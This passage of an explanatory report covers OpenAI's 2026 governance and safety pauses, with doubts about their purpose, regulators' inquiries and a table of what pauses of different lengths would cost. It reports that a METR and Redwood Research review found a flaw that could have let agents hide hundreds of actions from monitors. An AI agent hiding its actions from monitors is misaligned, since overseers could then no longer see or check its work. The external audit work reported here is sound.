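*OpenAI Report Card* concluded that the company had met "the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not the intent". It also expressed suspicion that Christiano's appointment was partly a public relations move. The OpenAI Foundation said its governance is stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions".

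Some people also doubted that the pauses were about safety. Yicai reported that online commentators described the August pause as marketing or a possible excuse for a disappointing training run. They pointed out that outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had made its systems safer.

According to Reuters, the research organizations METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review in 2026. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two organizations had not verified the repairs.

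Reviews like this can test OpenAI's safeguards but not its motives, which government investigators may learn more about. California's attorney general is investigating the July incident, and on October 14 the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from OpenAI about its safety incidents. Internal messages could show whether anyone cited the cost as a reason not to stop work, and whether the SSC heard that objection.

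### From two weeks to a year

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were too short to show how directors would treat a large loss. The table applies the earlier six-month example to halts of other lengths, using the same discount rate and valuation. The last column gives the smallest reduction in accident risk that would justify the loss, again assuming that an accident would do $1 trillion of harm and that each dollar of grants does a dollar of good.

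| Length of delay | Fall in the company's value | Foundation's loss | Break-even reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 0.3% | $0.5 billion | 0.05 percentage points |
| Two weeks | 0.4% | $0.7 billion | 0.07 |
| Six months | 4.7% | $8.8 billion | 0.88 |
| One year | 9.1% | $17.3 billion | 1.73 |

The actual pauses almost certainly cost less than the table suggests, because OpenAI kept selling its existing models. Directors who counted every dollar of lost grants could still have supported an 11-day pause if it made such an accident only 0.05 percentage points less likely. Directors who ignored the grants would have supported it too, so the short pauses can't show whether OpenAI's directors count lost grants or ignore them.

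A long halt could also cost more than the table shows, because customers and researchers who would wait two weeks might leave after six months.

OpenAI would also lose nearly $25 billion from operations during a six-month halt if losses continued at the second-quarter rate. Some of that may be accounting costs rather than cash, but the company would probably still have to raise billions of dollars from investors without a new model to offer them. If they refused, executives could again warn the directors that the company might not survive.
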